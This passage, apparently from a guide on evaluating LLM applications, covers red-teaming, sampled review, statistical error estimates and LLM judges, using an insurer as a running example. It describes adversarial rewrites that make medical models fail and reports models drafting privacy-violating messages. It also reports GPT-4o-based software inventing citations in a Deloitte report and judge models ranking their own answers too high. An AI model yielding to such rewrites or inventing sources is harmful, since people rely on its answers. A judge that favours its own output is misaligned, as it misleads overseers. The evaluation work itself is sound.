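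For each model, the researchers took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and had another model rewrite them. A rewrite might change the question to which drug is *not* the best choice, add several plausible options, or include an irrelevant story about a relative. It might also mention that colleagues favor a wrong answer, replace the correct option with "none of the options are correct", or give the patient an impossible body temperature of 48°C with an extra option for pointing this out. The software kept rewriting each question until the model answered incorrectly, for up to five rounds.

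The median model eventually failed 94% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Even the most resistant, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed 69%. A typical model with an initial score of 80% would therefore answer only about five questions in every hundred correctly throughout.

The fall is dramatic partly because the software had several tries. If a model got each rewritten question wrong 43% of the time, independently of the others, it would fail at least once in five tries with a probability of

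1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ ≈ 0.94

Most models failed within three rounds, so their error rate per try was probably above 43% but almost certainly well below 94%.

A second test used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. The software picked a criterion that a model had met and had only one try at rewriting the request to make the model miss it. This worked 76% of the time on average with the six best models.

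The privacy results may be the most useful for a hospital, because the failures did not depend on clever rewriting. In 81 scenarios, someone asked for a text that would break privacy rules, such as a message that revealed more about a patient than the recipient needed to know. The 15 models produced an unlawful text in an average of 86% of the scenarios. Adding a reminder to follow privacy law reduced this to 67%, so the reminder is worth including but far from a complete fix.

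Software chose the rewrites, ran the conversations and graded most of the responses. Physicians selected the grading criteria, helped write the scenarios for a bias test, and checked samples of the software's work. The automated privacy grader agreed with them on 93% of 200 responses. They judged 96% of the reversed questions medically valid, but only 86% of the questions with added options. A model can give a sensible answer to a faulty question and still be marked wrong, so a search that stops at the first "wrong" answer will tend to collect faulty questions. These probably account for some of the 94%.

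It's also unclear how many of the rewritten questions resemble anything a clinician would ask. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that tested medical models under altered conditions. Only 11 used scenarios that could plausibly arise in practice, including 8 of the 19 that involved experts, so involving experts doesn't guarantee realistic tests. The reviewers classed an earlier version of the study by Pan, Jian and colleagues as unrealistic and lacking expert involvement, although the published version describes the physicians' checks.

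They count wrong information as realistic if it could come from a patient's poor memory or a bad handover, and as unrealistic if its only purpose is to deceive the model. This distinction is useful for anyone writing test cases. By that standard, an insurer's red team could include a claim form with a mistyped date.

### Why the failure share is not a rate in use

A measured failure rate depends heavily on how the prompts were chosen. In the Stanford exercise, 156 of the 1,504 responses (10%) contained a hallucination. Pan, Jian and colleagues later gave their 15 models 131 of the Stanford prompts that were known to produce hallucinations. The nine commercial models hallucinated on 63% of these prompts on average, and the six open ones on 73%. The newer models were probably not six or seven times worse than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers had kept only the hardest prompts and used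 a different grader.

Magesh and colleagues make the same point about their own hallucination rate, which they did not intend as an unbiased estimate for all legal queries. They note that only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask.

A model may fail more often in ordinary use than it did in red-teaming. At UC Davis, about a third of an AI scribe's notes from ordinary visits had at least one error, compared with 20.1% of responses to the deliberately difficult prompts in Stanford's red-teaming. The tasks and grading standards differed, but a hospital that took 20% as its worst case could be wrong.

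To estimate how often a failure will occur in use, the insurer needs to know how common that kind of case is and how often the application fails on typical examples of it. Suppose the red team writes 40 cases about customers with two policies, and the assistant fails on 10. If 2% of the 8,000 monthly refusal letters go to such customers, that is 160 letters. At the red team's 25% failure rate, 40 of them would be faulty, but the team chose the most awkward cases it could think of, so the true number may be much lower. The insurer can find out by reading all 160 such letters from last month, which would take one handler about a week at ten minutes each.

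A random sample of 400 letters would include only about eight to customers with two policies, so reading such a sample from the start might not have replaced red-teaming. A failure that affects one letter in 10,000 would probably not appear in any sample the insurer could realistically read, yet that letter could tell a family that their burned-down house was uninsured. A deliberate search may be the only practical way to find such rare and severe failures before a customer does.

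The insurer often doesn't need to know the rate to act, either. If the assistant can tell a family with valid cover that they have none, and a simple check of the customer's other policies would prevent it, the insurer should add the check. The inventory would list the failure's rate as "unknown" and note that red-teaming found it.

A red team that finds nothing provides much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. The application may be good, or the team may have been too small, tired or rushed to find its failures. The insurer should record who took part, how long they spent and which kinds of case they tried.

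### Who is missing from the panel

People write the cases they know. Chang, Farah and colleagues list dermatology, psychiatry and anesthesiology among their participants' departments, but not nursing or pharmacy. A pharmacist might have written more cases about drug interactions, and a ward nurse more about handovers. All the prompts were in English, the event took place at one academic center, and no clinical ethicists reviewed the responses. Some other medical exercises have included bioethicists, according to *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review.

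Red-teaming should include patients if they will use the application themselves. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested a model on 80 fictional cases, each worded as a patient, a general physician and an orthopedic specialist might put it. The model made the most safety-critical errors with the patient's wording, particularly failures to recognize that a case was urgent. A panel of surgeons would probably have phrased the questions like surgeons and missed many of these errors.

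Something similar may happen in law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer describe their problems in everyday language and often start from popular misconceptions, which a model may accept and build on. This is more a plausible prediction than a measured result. The tools Magesh and colleagues tested did best on questions with a false premise. However, the test had only 22 such questions, and the false premises a legal scholar writes may be much tidier than the misconceptions of a worried tenant.

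At the insurer, the most useful addition to the red team might be someone from the call center. The claims lawyer knows whether a letter is legally correct, but call center staff hear from customers who misunderstood what to do next. A new claims handler would also be useful. Experienced handlers tend to include the details the assistant needs in their requests, while a beginner may leave out the policy amendment and not notice that it is also missing from the letter.

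## Sampled review of live outputs

Unlike red-teaming, sampled review of live letters lets the insurer estimate how many customers receive a letter that wrongly denies them cover, but only if the sample is random and the reviewers notice the errors in it.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. Software can draw the sample, but it needs a complete list of outputs, which many organizations don't have. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes 87 papers and three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. Workshop participants complained that logs were scattered across several systems and that they didn't know which AI tools staff were using on their own devices. If a claims handler drafts letters with a chatbot on a personal phone,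 those letters won't be on the list, so they can't be sampled for review.

The insurer should keep both the assistant's draft, to judge how well the application works, and the letter the handler sent, to see what the customer received. Handlers had corrected two of the six wrong deadlines in the insurer's inventory, so the error rate was 1.5% for drafts but 1% for letters.

Reviewers then need something reliable to check against, and earlier human work has errors of its own. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 53 clinician-written notes from a public collection with the transcripts of the same consultations. All 53 had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7. The standard was strict, since more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts and a good doctor leaves some facts out on purpose. Even so, a hospital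 that graded AI notes against these would sometimes mark correct output as wrong. The transcript is a safer standard for a hospital, and the policy and claim file are safer for the insurer.

### How many outputs to read

Suppose reviewers read n random letters and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%, which works out at about

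p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an insurer reads 300 of the 8,000 refusal letters it sends each month and finds no faults, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the fault rate at about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. The insurer could still be sending 80 faulty letters a month.

The same calculation gives the number of letters needed to see a rare failure at all. For a failure that occurs once in 500 outputs, 1,500 reviews give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

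1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Reading 1,500 letters at ten minutes each would take 250 hours. The rate would also remain very uncertain, because one case in 1,500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 270 to one in 60,000.

When reviewers do find errors, they can put a confidence interval around the observed rate. The textbook formula is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

where p̂ is the observed rate. For 6 wrong deadlines in 400 letters, it gives 1.5% plus or minus 1.2 points, or 0.3% to 2.7%. But this formula works badly for rare errors. With no errors in the sample, it gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, as if 300 clean letters proved that the assistant never fails. Wilson's formula is better, and most statistical software includes it:

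(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the same 6 errors in 400 letters, this gives 0.7% to 3.2%, the interval in the insurer's inventory. Reviewing four times as many letters with the same error rate (24 errors in 1,600) would give 1.0% to 2.2%, only about half as wide.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many outputs people read, and hardly at all on what share of the total they read. A sample of 400 letters is about as informative when drawn from 80,000 as from 8,000. The Open Rights Group found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the Home Office's asylum summaries, but the small percentage was not a problem in itself. If the Home Office had generated 100,000 summaries, 0.3% would have been 300, enough for a rough estimate of the overall failure rate but not for rare failures.

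Both formulas assume that each output is an independent draw. Related outputs tend to share errors, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. Fox and colleagues cite their own audit of three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes from the same 142 consultations. At least one verified failure appeared in 31.3% of the notes, with an interval of 27.0% to 35.6%. Wilson's formula would give a slightly narrower interval, 27.6% to 35.2%. The difference is probably because each consultation produced about four notes, and a confusing consultation can cause errors in all four. An insurer that sends several letters about one claim has the same problem, and could avoid it by sampling claims and reading one random letter from each.

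The audit also illustrates why it is useful to review live outputs. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented dates and identity details, information that a real patient record would have supplied, the failure rate fell to 24.8%. About a fifth of the failing notes therefore failed only because of errors that the scribes might not make inside a hospital's own software.

### Reading more of the risky outputs

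High-risk outputs deserve more attention than others. Suppose the insurer produces 10,000 letters, of which 500 are high-risk because they refuse very large claims. A simple random sample of 400 letters would contain only about 20 of these. The insurer can instead use stratified sampling, drawing 200 letters at random from the high-risk group and 200 from the rest.

| Group | Letters | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated faulty letters |
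|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 500 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 30 |
| Other | 9,500 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 95 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 14 | 1.25% | 125 |

To get the overall rate, the insurer has to weight each group by its share of all the letters:

(0.05 × 6%) + (0.95 × 1%) = 1.25%

Dividing the 14 errors by the 400 letters reviewed gives a misleading error rate of 3.5%, or 350 faulty letters, because high-risk letters make up half of the sample but only 5% of the total. Teams that send doubtful outputs to experts and randomly sample the rest also need to weight each group's results by its share of all outputs.

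Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary letters. Two errors in 200 are compatible with an error rate of 0.3% to 3.6%, or about 26 to 340 faulty letters among the 9,500. For the high-risk group, the range is about 17 to 51 faulty letters. If the insurer mainly wants a more precise estimate of the overall error rate, it should use the next 200 reviews on ordinary letters. But if errors in large refusals could ruin people, it may be sensible to review more high-risk letters instead and accept a less precise total.

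Reviewers have to group the letters by something recorded for every letter before anyone reads it, such as the size of the claim. If a reviewer moves a letter into the high-risk group after finding an error in it, the error rate will be too high for that group and too low for the other.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

A reader who stops finding new kinds of failure may still have missed some. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much is missing, which grew out of their wartime codebreaking. For an error inventory, the Good–Turing estimate is

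chance that the next output shows a new failure mode ≈ number of failure modes seen exactly once ÷ number of outputs read

Suppose reviewers read 300 random letters and find nine failure modes, four of which appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next letter shows a new failure mode is 4 ÷ 300, or about 1.3%.

The easiest way to see why it works is to set aside each letter in turn and check whether it shows a failure that appears in none of the other 299. Only four letters do, the ones with the four failures seen once. A reader who has read all the other letters would therefore find a new failure in about 4 letters out of 300, and should find one in the next letter about as often.

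For 8,000 letters a month, 1.3% is about 107 letters with a failure that isn't on the list. These letters probably involve several rarer failure modes, because a random sample of 300 letters would miss a single mode that common only about 2% of the time.

The estimate assumes that:

- reviewers chose the letters at random and independently, and the next letter comes from the same mix of claims;
- nobody has changed the application in the meantime;
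- reviewers notice every failure and apply the same definitions throughout;
- no letter contains more than one new failure mode. Otherwise the result is the expected number of new failure modes in the next letter, which is slightly higher than the chance of seeing any.

The third assumption causes the most trouble. An expert who splits categories finely will find more failures that appear only once than an expert who uses broad categories, which raises the estimate. The estimate is also rough because it rests on so few cases. Two failures that each appeared once would have given 0.7%, and six would have given 2%. Nor does the estimate measure severity, so the unseen failures could be misspelled street names or letters that wrongly deny cover for a burned-down house.

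### Complaints and incident reports

Customers read every letter, while reviewers read a few hundred. Complaints can therefore reveal failures too rare for any affordable sample, and the insurer first learned of the wrong deadlines from one. But the number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = number of errors × share that customers notice × share of those who report them

Suppose the assistant sends 120 wrong deadlines and 720 wrong titles in a month. A customer whose amendment allows 60 days has little reason to doubt a letter that gives 30, so perhaps 2% notice and half of those complain, which makes about one complaint. If everyone notices being called "Mr." instead of "Dr." and 5% complain, the insurer gets 36 complaints about titles. A manager who ranked the failures by complaints would fix the titles first. Customers are also unlikely to complain about an error in their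 favor.

Thumbs-down buttons have similar problems. A participant in NIST's workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues, expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback, or to answer only if they were unhappy. A customer who receives a refusal letter may be unhappy because the letter is wrong or because it correctly refuses the claim. Others never report problems because reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

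Public databases of AI incidents are no better for measuring rates. Another participant said that which incidents get recorded depends heavily on news coverage, and each database uses its own criteria for what to include. Ten reports about one hospital chatbot and none about another may only mean that a journalist wrote about the first. These databases are more useful for suggesting what to look for.

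Deloitte's report for the Australian government shows how outsiders can find errors that an organization's own checks miss. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired Deloitte to examine a welfare system that automatically penalizes jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Emails the department later released show that an official looked at the references on July 1, 2025, three days before delivery, and sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", including broken links in 11 footnotes. Some of the links were broken only by a stray space in the address.

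In August, a welfare academic told a journalist that the final report cited works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed it did not exist. Deloitte replied on August 22 that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list, and corrected 11 footnotes. Six of these cited the invented book, although the journalist's message had listed only five pages. On August 27 the journalist identified another error, a quotation attributed to a court order that did not contain it.

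The revised report disclosed that Deloitte had used software based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*. CFO Dive reported a refund of more than A$97,000 on a contract worth about A$440,000. In an apology letter, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

The official's check found the errors that were visible on the page. A broken link is easy to notice, but an invented book with a plausible title and a real publisher looks fine until somebody searches for it. Looking up a small random sample of references would probably have been enough to find an error. The department's list of references has 141 footnotes, and a random sample of 20 would have had about an 83% chance of including at least one of the 11 that Deloitte later corrected.

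The academic proved that the report contained invented sources, but nobody could have calculated an error rate from those findings. The academic presumably knew the literature on welfare law well enough to notice that a cited book didn't exist. Invented sources on a subject that no specialist checked would have gone unnoticed. A complaint like this should prompt the organization to check a random sample, so that it can estimate whether 11 footnotes are bad or 40.

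### Errors that reviewers miss

After the invented sources came to light, someone checked the Deloitte report's references one at a time. The results are in a spreadsheet that DEWR also released, and even this check was inconsistent. Two footnotes cite the same investigation by Australia's ombudsman as report number 3 of 2017. The checker marked one for correction, noting that it was report number 2, but marked the other "accurate".

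The physicians in the PcMED Project's study missed two thirds of the erroneous replies they checked, so the lapse is not unusual. Seeing the AI's answer first seems to be part of the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

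| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The suggestions were simulated and the task was judging images, so the figures don't carry over to insurance letters, but a wrong draft probably makes a letter reviewer more likely to err too. A reviewer can guard against this by working out the deadline and the excess from the policy and writing them down before opening the draft.

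Rare failures are even harder to catch, because people tend to overlook things that seldom occur. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined this "prevalence effect" in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In one experiment, students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average.

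Taking a majority vote among seven students made this slightly worse. If each person catches an error with probability p, and the three members of a panel judge independently, the majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote of three reviewers catches 90% of errors when each reviewer catches 80%, but only 48.4% when each catches 48.9%, the students' average. Voting makes a group more accurate only if its members are usually right. This is another reason to recheck every letter that even one reviewer flags.

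The participants were students looking at cells, and the experimenters told them how common the cancerous ones were. A claims handler comparing a letter with a policy has more information to work with. But an error rate of 1.5% is much lower than 10%, so boredom may be a bigger problem at the insurer.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Of the images needing labels, 20% showed cancerous cells, but the researchers varied that share in the practice images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed them, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. They also raised more false alarms, which at the insurer would mean giving some outputs an unneeded second look.

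The evidence is mixed on whether missing information is the hardest error to notice. *For the record* notes that to catch an omission, a reviewer has to recognize that something is absent instead of correcting text that is already there. However, Fox and colleagues cite a study of planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

Planted errors can test the insurer's reviewers as well as its claims handlers. Suppose the insurer mixes 40 into the sample and the reviewers catch 28, or 70%. If they also found wrong deadlines in 1.5% of the real letters, a better estimate of the true rate is

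1.5% ÷ 0.70 ≈ 2.1%

The correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that every reported error is genuine. A second person can confirm the reported errors. The correction is approximate, since catching 28 of 40 planted errors is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 55% to 82%. It also applies when reviewers find no errors. If they catch 70% of errors and find none in 300 letters, the error rate is probably below 1.4%, rather than the 1% limit that would apply if they caught every error. If they catch only a third, the limit is 3%.

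Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people who monitor AI systems mostly ignore this kind of uncertainty. The insurer's inventory could at least record the reviewers' catch rate next to the error rate.

### When to test again

Practitioners have not agreed on how often to retest. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether elapsed time or particular events should trigger a new test. The insurer can reasonably use both triggers. It should test a new model, prompt or document search before release. A small random sample every month can catch unannounced changes, such as a feature the vendor added to an existing product.

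Error rates can also change when the software stays the same. Suppose 15% of letters about amended policies give the wrong deadline, and all other letters give the right one. If one policy in ten has an amendment, the overall error rate is 1.5%. If the insurer sells more amendments and the share rises to one in five, the error rate doubles to 3%. Rerunning last year's 400 test letters would not reveal this, because they would still contain the old mix of policies.

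The insurer can watch for this kind of change without reading any letters. It already knows how many of its customers have amendments, so it can track that share and recalculate the expected error rate. Reviewers would still have to check that the 15% holds, since the new amendments may be more complicated than the old ones.

An apparent change in the error rate between months may be due to chance. If reviewers find 6 errors in 400 letters in February and 12 in 400 in June, the observed error rate has doubled, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.6 to +3.6 percentage points, so the true rate may not have changed. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

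NIST's workshop participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, and some said it was unclear what to do once monitoring found something unusual. The insurer could decide in advance that a month of suspicious results leads to another 400 reviews, and that a second bad result suspends the assistant for the affected type of letter. It shouldn't have to wait for statistical significance before acting on a failure that could make somebody lose their home.

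### Comparing two versions task by task

Before switching to a new version, the insurer can run both versions on the same tasks, such as 400 past claims with agreed correct answers.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 343 | 9 | 352 |
| Old version fails | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 361 | 39 | 400 |

The pass rate rises from 88% to 90.25% because the new version fixes 18 tasks and breaks nine that used to work. A manager who saw only the two pass rates would not know about the nine. Claims handlers wouldn't know either, and they may have stopped checking for errors that the old version never made.

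To find out whether the gain could be due to chance, the insurer can use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 373 tasks on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each of the other 27 is as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's statistic is

(fixed − broken)² ÷ (fixed + broken) = (18 − 9)² ÷ 27 = 3.0

This is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. With so few changed tasks, an exact calculation is better. An equally good version would do this well 6.1% of the time, which is the chance of at least 18 heads in 27 coin tosses. The 95% interval for the gain is −0.3 to +4.8 points.

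In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) recommend the exact test, applied in the other direction to detect a decline. They studied models altered to run faster or more cheaply. In one case, they stored some of the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with less precision, and its accuracy across several benchmarks fell by 0.79 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks would have made the drop look like noise. The task-by-task test showed that a drop like this would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 trials.

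The task-by-task comparison is much more sensitive because both versions run on the same hard and easy tasks. In the insurer's example, it gives a margin of plus or minus 2.5 points, while treating the two pass rates as independent would give plus or minus 4.3.

Even so, 400 tasks are too few to confirm a small gain reliably. From a formula that Kübler and colleagues give, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is about

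6.2 × (share of tasks that change) ÷ (difference)²

If 6.75% of tasks change and the true gain is 2.25 points, the insurer needs about 825 tasks.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping tasks on which the versions are unlikely to differ. They removed almost half of one large benchmark and kept most of the informative tasks. An insurer should be cautious about copying this, because the shorter list no longer gives a meaningful error rate and the next update may break a task that no earlier update affected. Their altered models were also close copies of the originals. A supplier's new model will probably differ more from the old one. For example, newer versions of ChatGPT failed prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled well.

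Some of the nine tasks that seem broken may not be. Even with its randomness setting at zero, a model's answer can depend on the hardware or on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work in which such effects shifted the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. The insurer can measure this noise by running the old version twice. If the results of 20 tasks change between those runs, 27 changes after an update are unremarkable.

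The insurer should then run the nine tasks several more times on both versions and read the results. Suppose seven of them pass on most attempts, and the other two fail every time because the new version no longer looks up a customer's second policy. Those two failures matter more than the 2.25 points. The insurer could fix the lookup before release, or keep the old version for customers with two policies. Either way, it would add the failure to the inventory and include a separate group of two-policy letters in the next month's sample.

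## Automated judges and automated error sorting

A claims handler who spends ten minutes on each letter needs about 67 hours to check a monthly sample of 400 refusal letters. An LLM judge could check all 8,000 overnight, but the insurer has to measure how often the judge is wrong before treating the share of letters it flags as an error rate.

### Setting up a judge

A judge is easier to check when it looks for one failure mode and answers yes or no, because an expert can say whether a "yes" is correct but not whether a quality score of 7 out of 10 is. For the invented-facts category, the insurer might ask the judge, "Does this letter say anything about the claim or the customer that no document on file supports?"

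Claims experts then label a few hundred letters with their own answers. The insurer can put some of these in the judge's prompt as examples and use others to improve the wording of the question. It holds out the rest and tests the judge on them only after the wording is final, because a prompt adjusted until it works on 50 particular letters will probably do worse on new ones.

The judge also needs the documents that a human reviewer would use. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) made 416 copies of correct agent runs in a simulated patient-record system and planted one error in each, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six judge models looked for the errors. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and flagged the faulty ones no more often. When they saw the full trace, including the patient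 records, they flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 6% of the correct ones.

The traces included the agent's reasoning, which made the judges worse at detecting misreported values. The insurer should therefore give its judge the policy, the amendments and the claim file, but perhaps not the assistant's explanation of its draft.

A narrow question may also prevent a judge from identifying a contradiction and still rating the run safe. Ghafouri read 40 safe verdicts, and in nine of them the judge had written in its explanation that a reported value contradicted the record.

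### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose the insurer's held-out set is a random sample of 200 letters.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find an invented fact | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Experts find none | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty letters that the judge flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of good letters that it passes, 171 of 180, or 95%. Some papers swap the two terms because they treat a correct output as the "positive" case, so a buyer should check which convention a supplier uses.

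Both figures are more useful than the overall agreement rate. This judge agrees with the experts on 93.5% of the letters, but even a judge that passed every letter would agree on 90%.

### Correcting the count

Now suppose the judge flags 12% of all 8,000 letters. Some of those flags are false alarms, and some faulty letters have no flag:

share flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

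Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 9.3%.

Prediction-powered inference reaches a similar answer without using sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge on a labeled random sample:

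true rate ≈ judge's rate on all outputs + average of (human label − judge label)

A label is 1 for a faulty letter and 0 for a good one. In the sample of 200, the experts found 20 faulty letters and the judge flagged 25, so the average difference between the expert's label and the judge's is (20 − 25) ÷ 200, or −2.5 percentage points. The estimate is 12% − 2.5%, or 9.5%. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when the judge is less accurate.

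Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these approximate margins for the insurer:

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw count | 12.0% | ±0.7 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
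| Rogan–Gladen correction | 9.3% | ±4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.5% | ±3.6 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 9.7% | ±3.1 |

The raw count has by far the smallest margin of error, but it estimates the wrong quantity, the share of letters that the judge flags. The Rogan–Gladen correction is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, with seven judges on a public collection of votes about chatbot answers. On an easier benchmark, a judge built on GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from human labels alone.

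The insurer would need to read about 365 random letters to match the tuned version by hand. The judge therefore saves about 165 letters, or 27 hours of reading, which is useful but less than you might expect from 8,000 automatic verdicts.

The rates of rare failures are harder to estimate. If a judge with the same accuracy looked for wrong deadlines, which affect 1.5% of letters, it would flag 96 of the 120 faulty letters and 394 good ones. The corrected rate would then depend heavily on the judge's specificity, which the insurer knows only roughly. Passing 171 of 180 good letters is compatible with a specificity anywhere from 91% to 97%. If the insurer used 95% in the correction but the true specificity were 96%, the corrected rate would come out at about 0.2% instead of 1.5%.

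A corrected rate can even be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by models were in a catalog. For one catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### When the corrections fail

Suppose the insurer reuses February's 200 labels in June, when the true rate of invented facts has risen to 20%. If the judge still catches 80% of the letters with invented facts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags 20% of all letters (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05). Prediction-powered inference still subtracts 2.5 points and gives 17.5%, because it assumes that the labeled letters are a random sample of the letters it is correcting. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes instead that the judge's two rates haven't changed, so it gives the correct 20%. Lee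 and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they can change when the judge grades another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used judges to compare two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models widened this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

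The correction made things worse because the judge graded Gemma much less accurately than Qwen. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by that sum minus 1, which is about 0.09 for Gemma, so a one-point error in the share flagged becomes an 11-point error in the result. Calibrating each model separately gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points.

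An insurer could make the same mistake by measuring its judge on the old version of the assistant and then using that judge to decide whether the new version is better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It used a sample built around AI-written reviews to measure a judge that compares points from reviews of scientific papers, then applied the correction to pairs of human reviews as well. It acknowledges that this is "a plausible but untested assumption".

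The safest remedy for both problems is to label a fresh random sample from each version the insurer wants to measure. Fiedler also recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their confidence intervals. These figures belong in the insurer's inventory next to any rate that came from a judge.

### How judges compare with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) finds that across 13 healthcare studies, LLM judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. The agreement rate can depend on what counts as the expert view. In one study, the judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

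Judges can also flag far too many responses. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge flagged 44% of 120 clinical responses as unsafe, while most clinicians objected to only eight (6.7%). The judge caught all eight, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as about two thirds. Only 15% of its flags were correct. In another set, clinicians could assess 46 responses that this judge had flagged as unsafe and a second judge model had rated safe. They agreed with the second judge on all 46, so it is worth trying more than one judge model before settling on a prompt.

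There is less evidence from law. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a judge and four legal experts classified 50 appeal cases, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.45. The paper calls this substantial, but by the usual convention it is moderate.

Experts also disagree with each other, and an automated judge can sometimes match one group's scores more closely than a second group of experts does. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), scores from a jury of several models had a correlation of 0.68 with those of the expert panels that first scored the diagnoses, while a second human panel's scores had a correlation of 0.40. The second panel rescored only 30 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

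### Judges that prefer their own answers

If the insurer's assistant and its judge use the same model, the judge may be too lenient. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that practicing US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question with authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that ranks its own answers highly only because they are good isn't counted as biased.

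All eight models ranked their own answers too high, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria made little difference. Naming the author of each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

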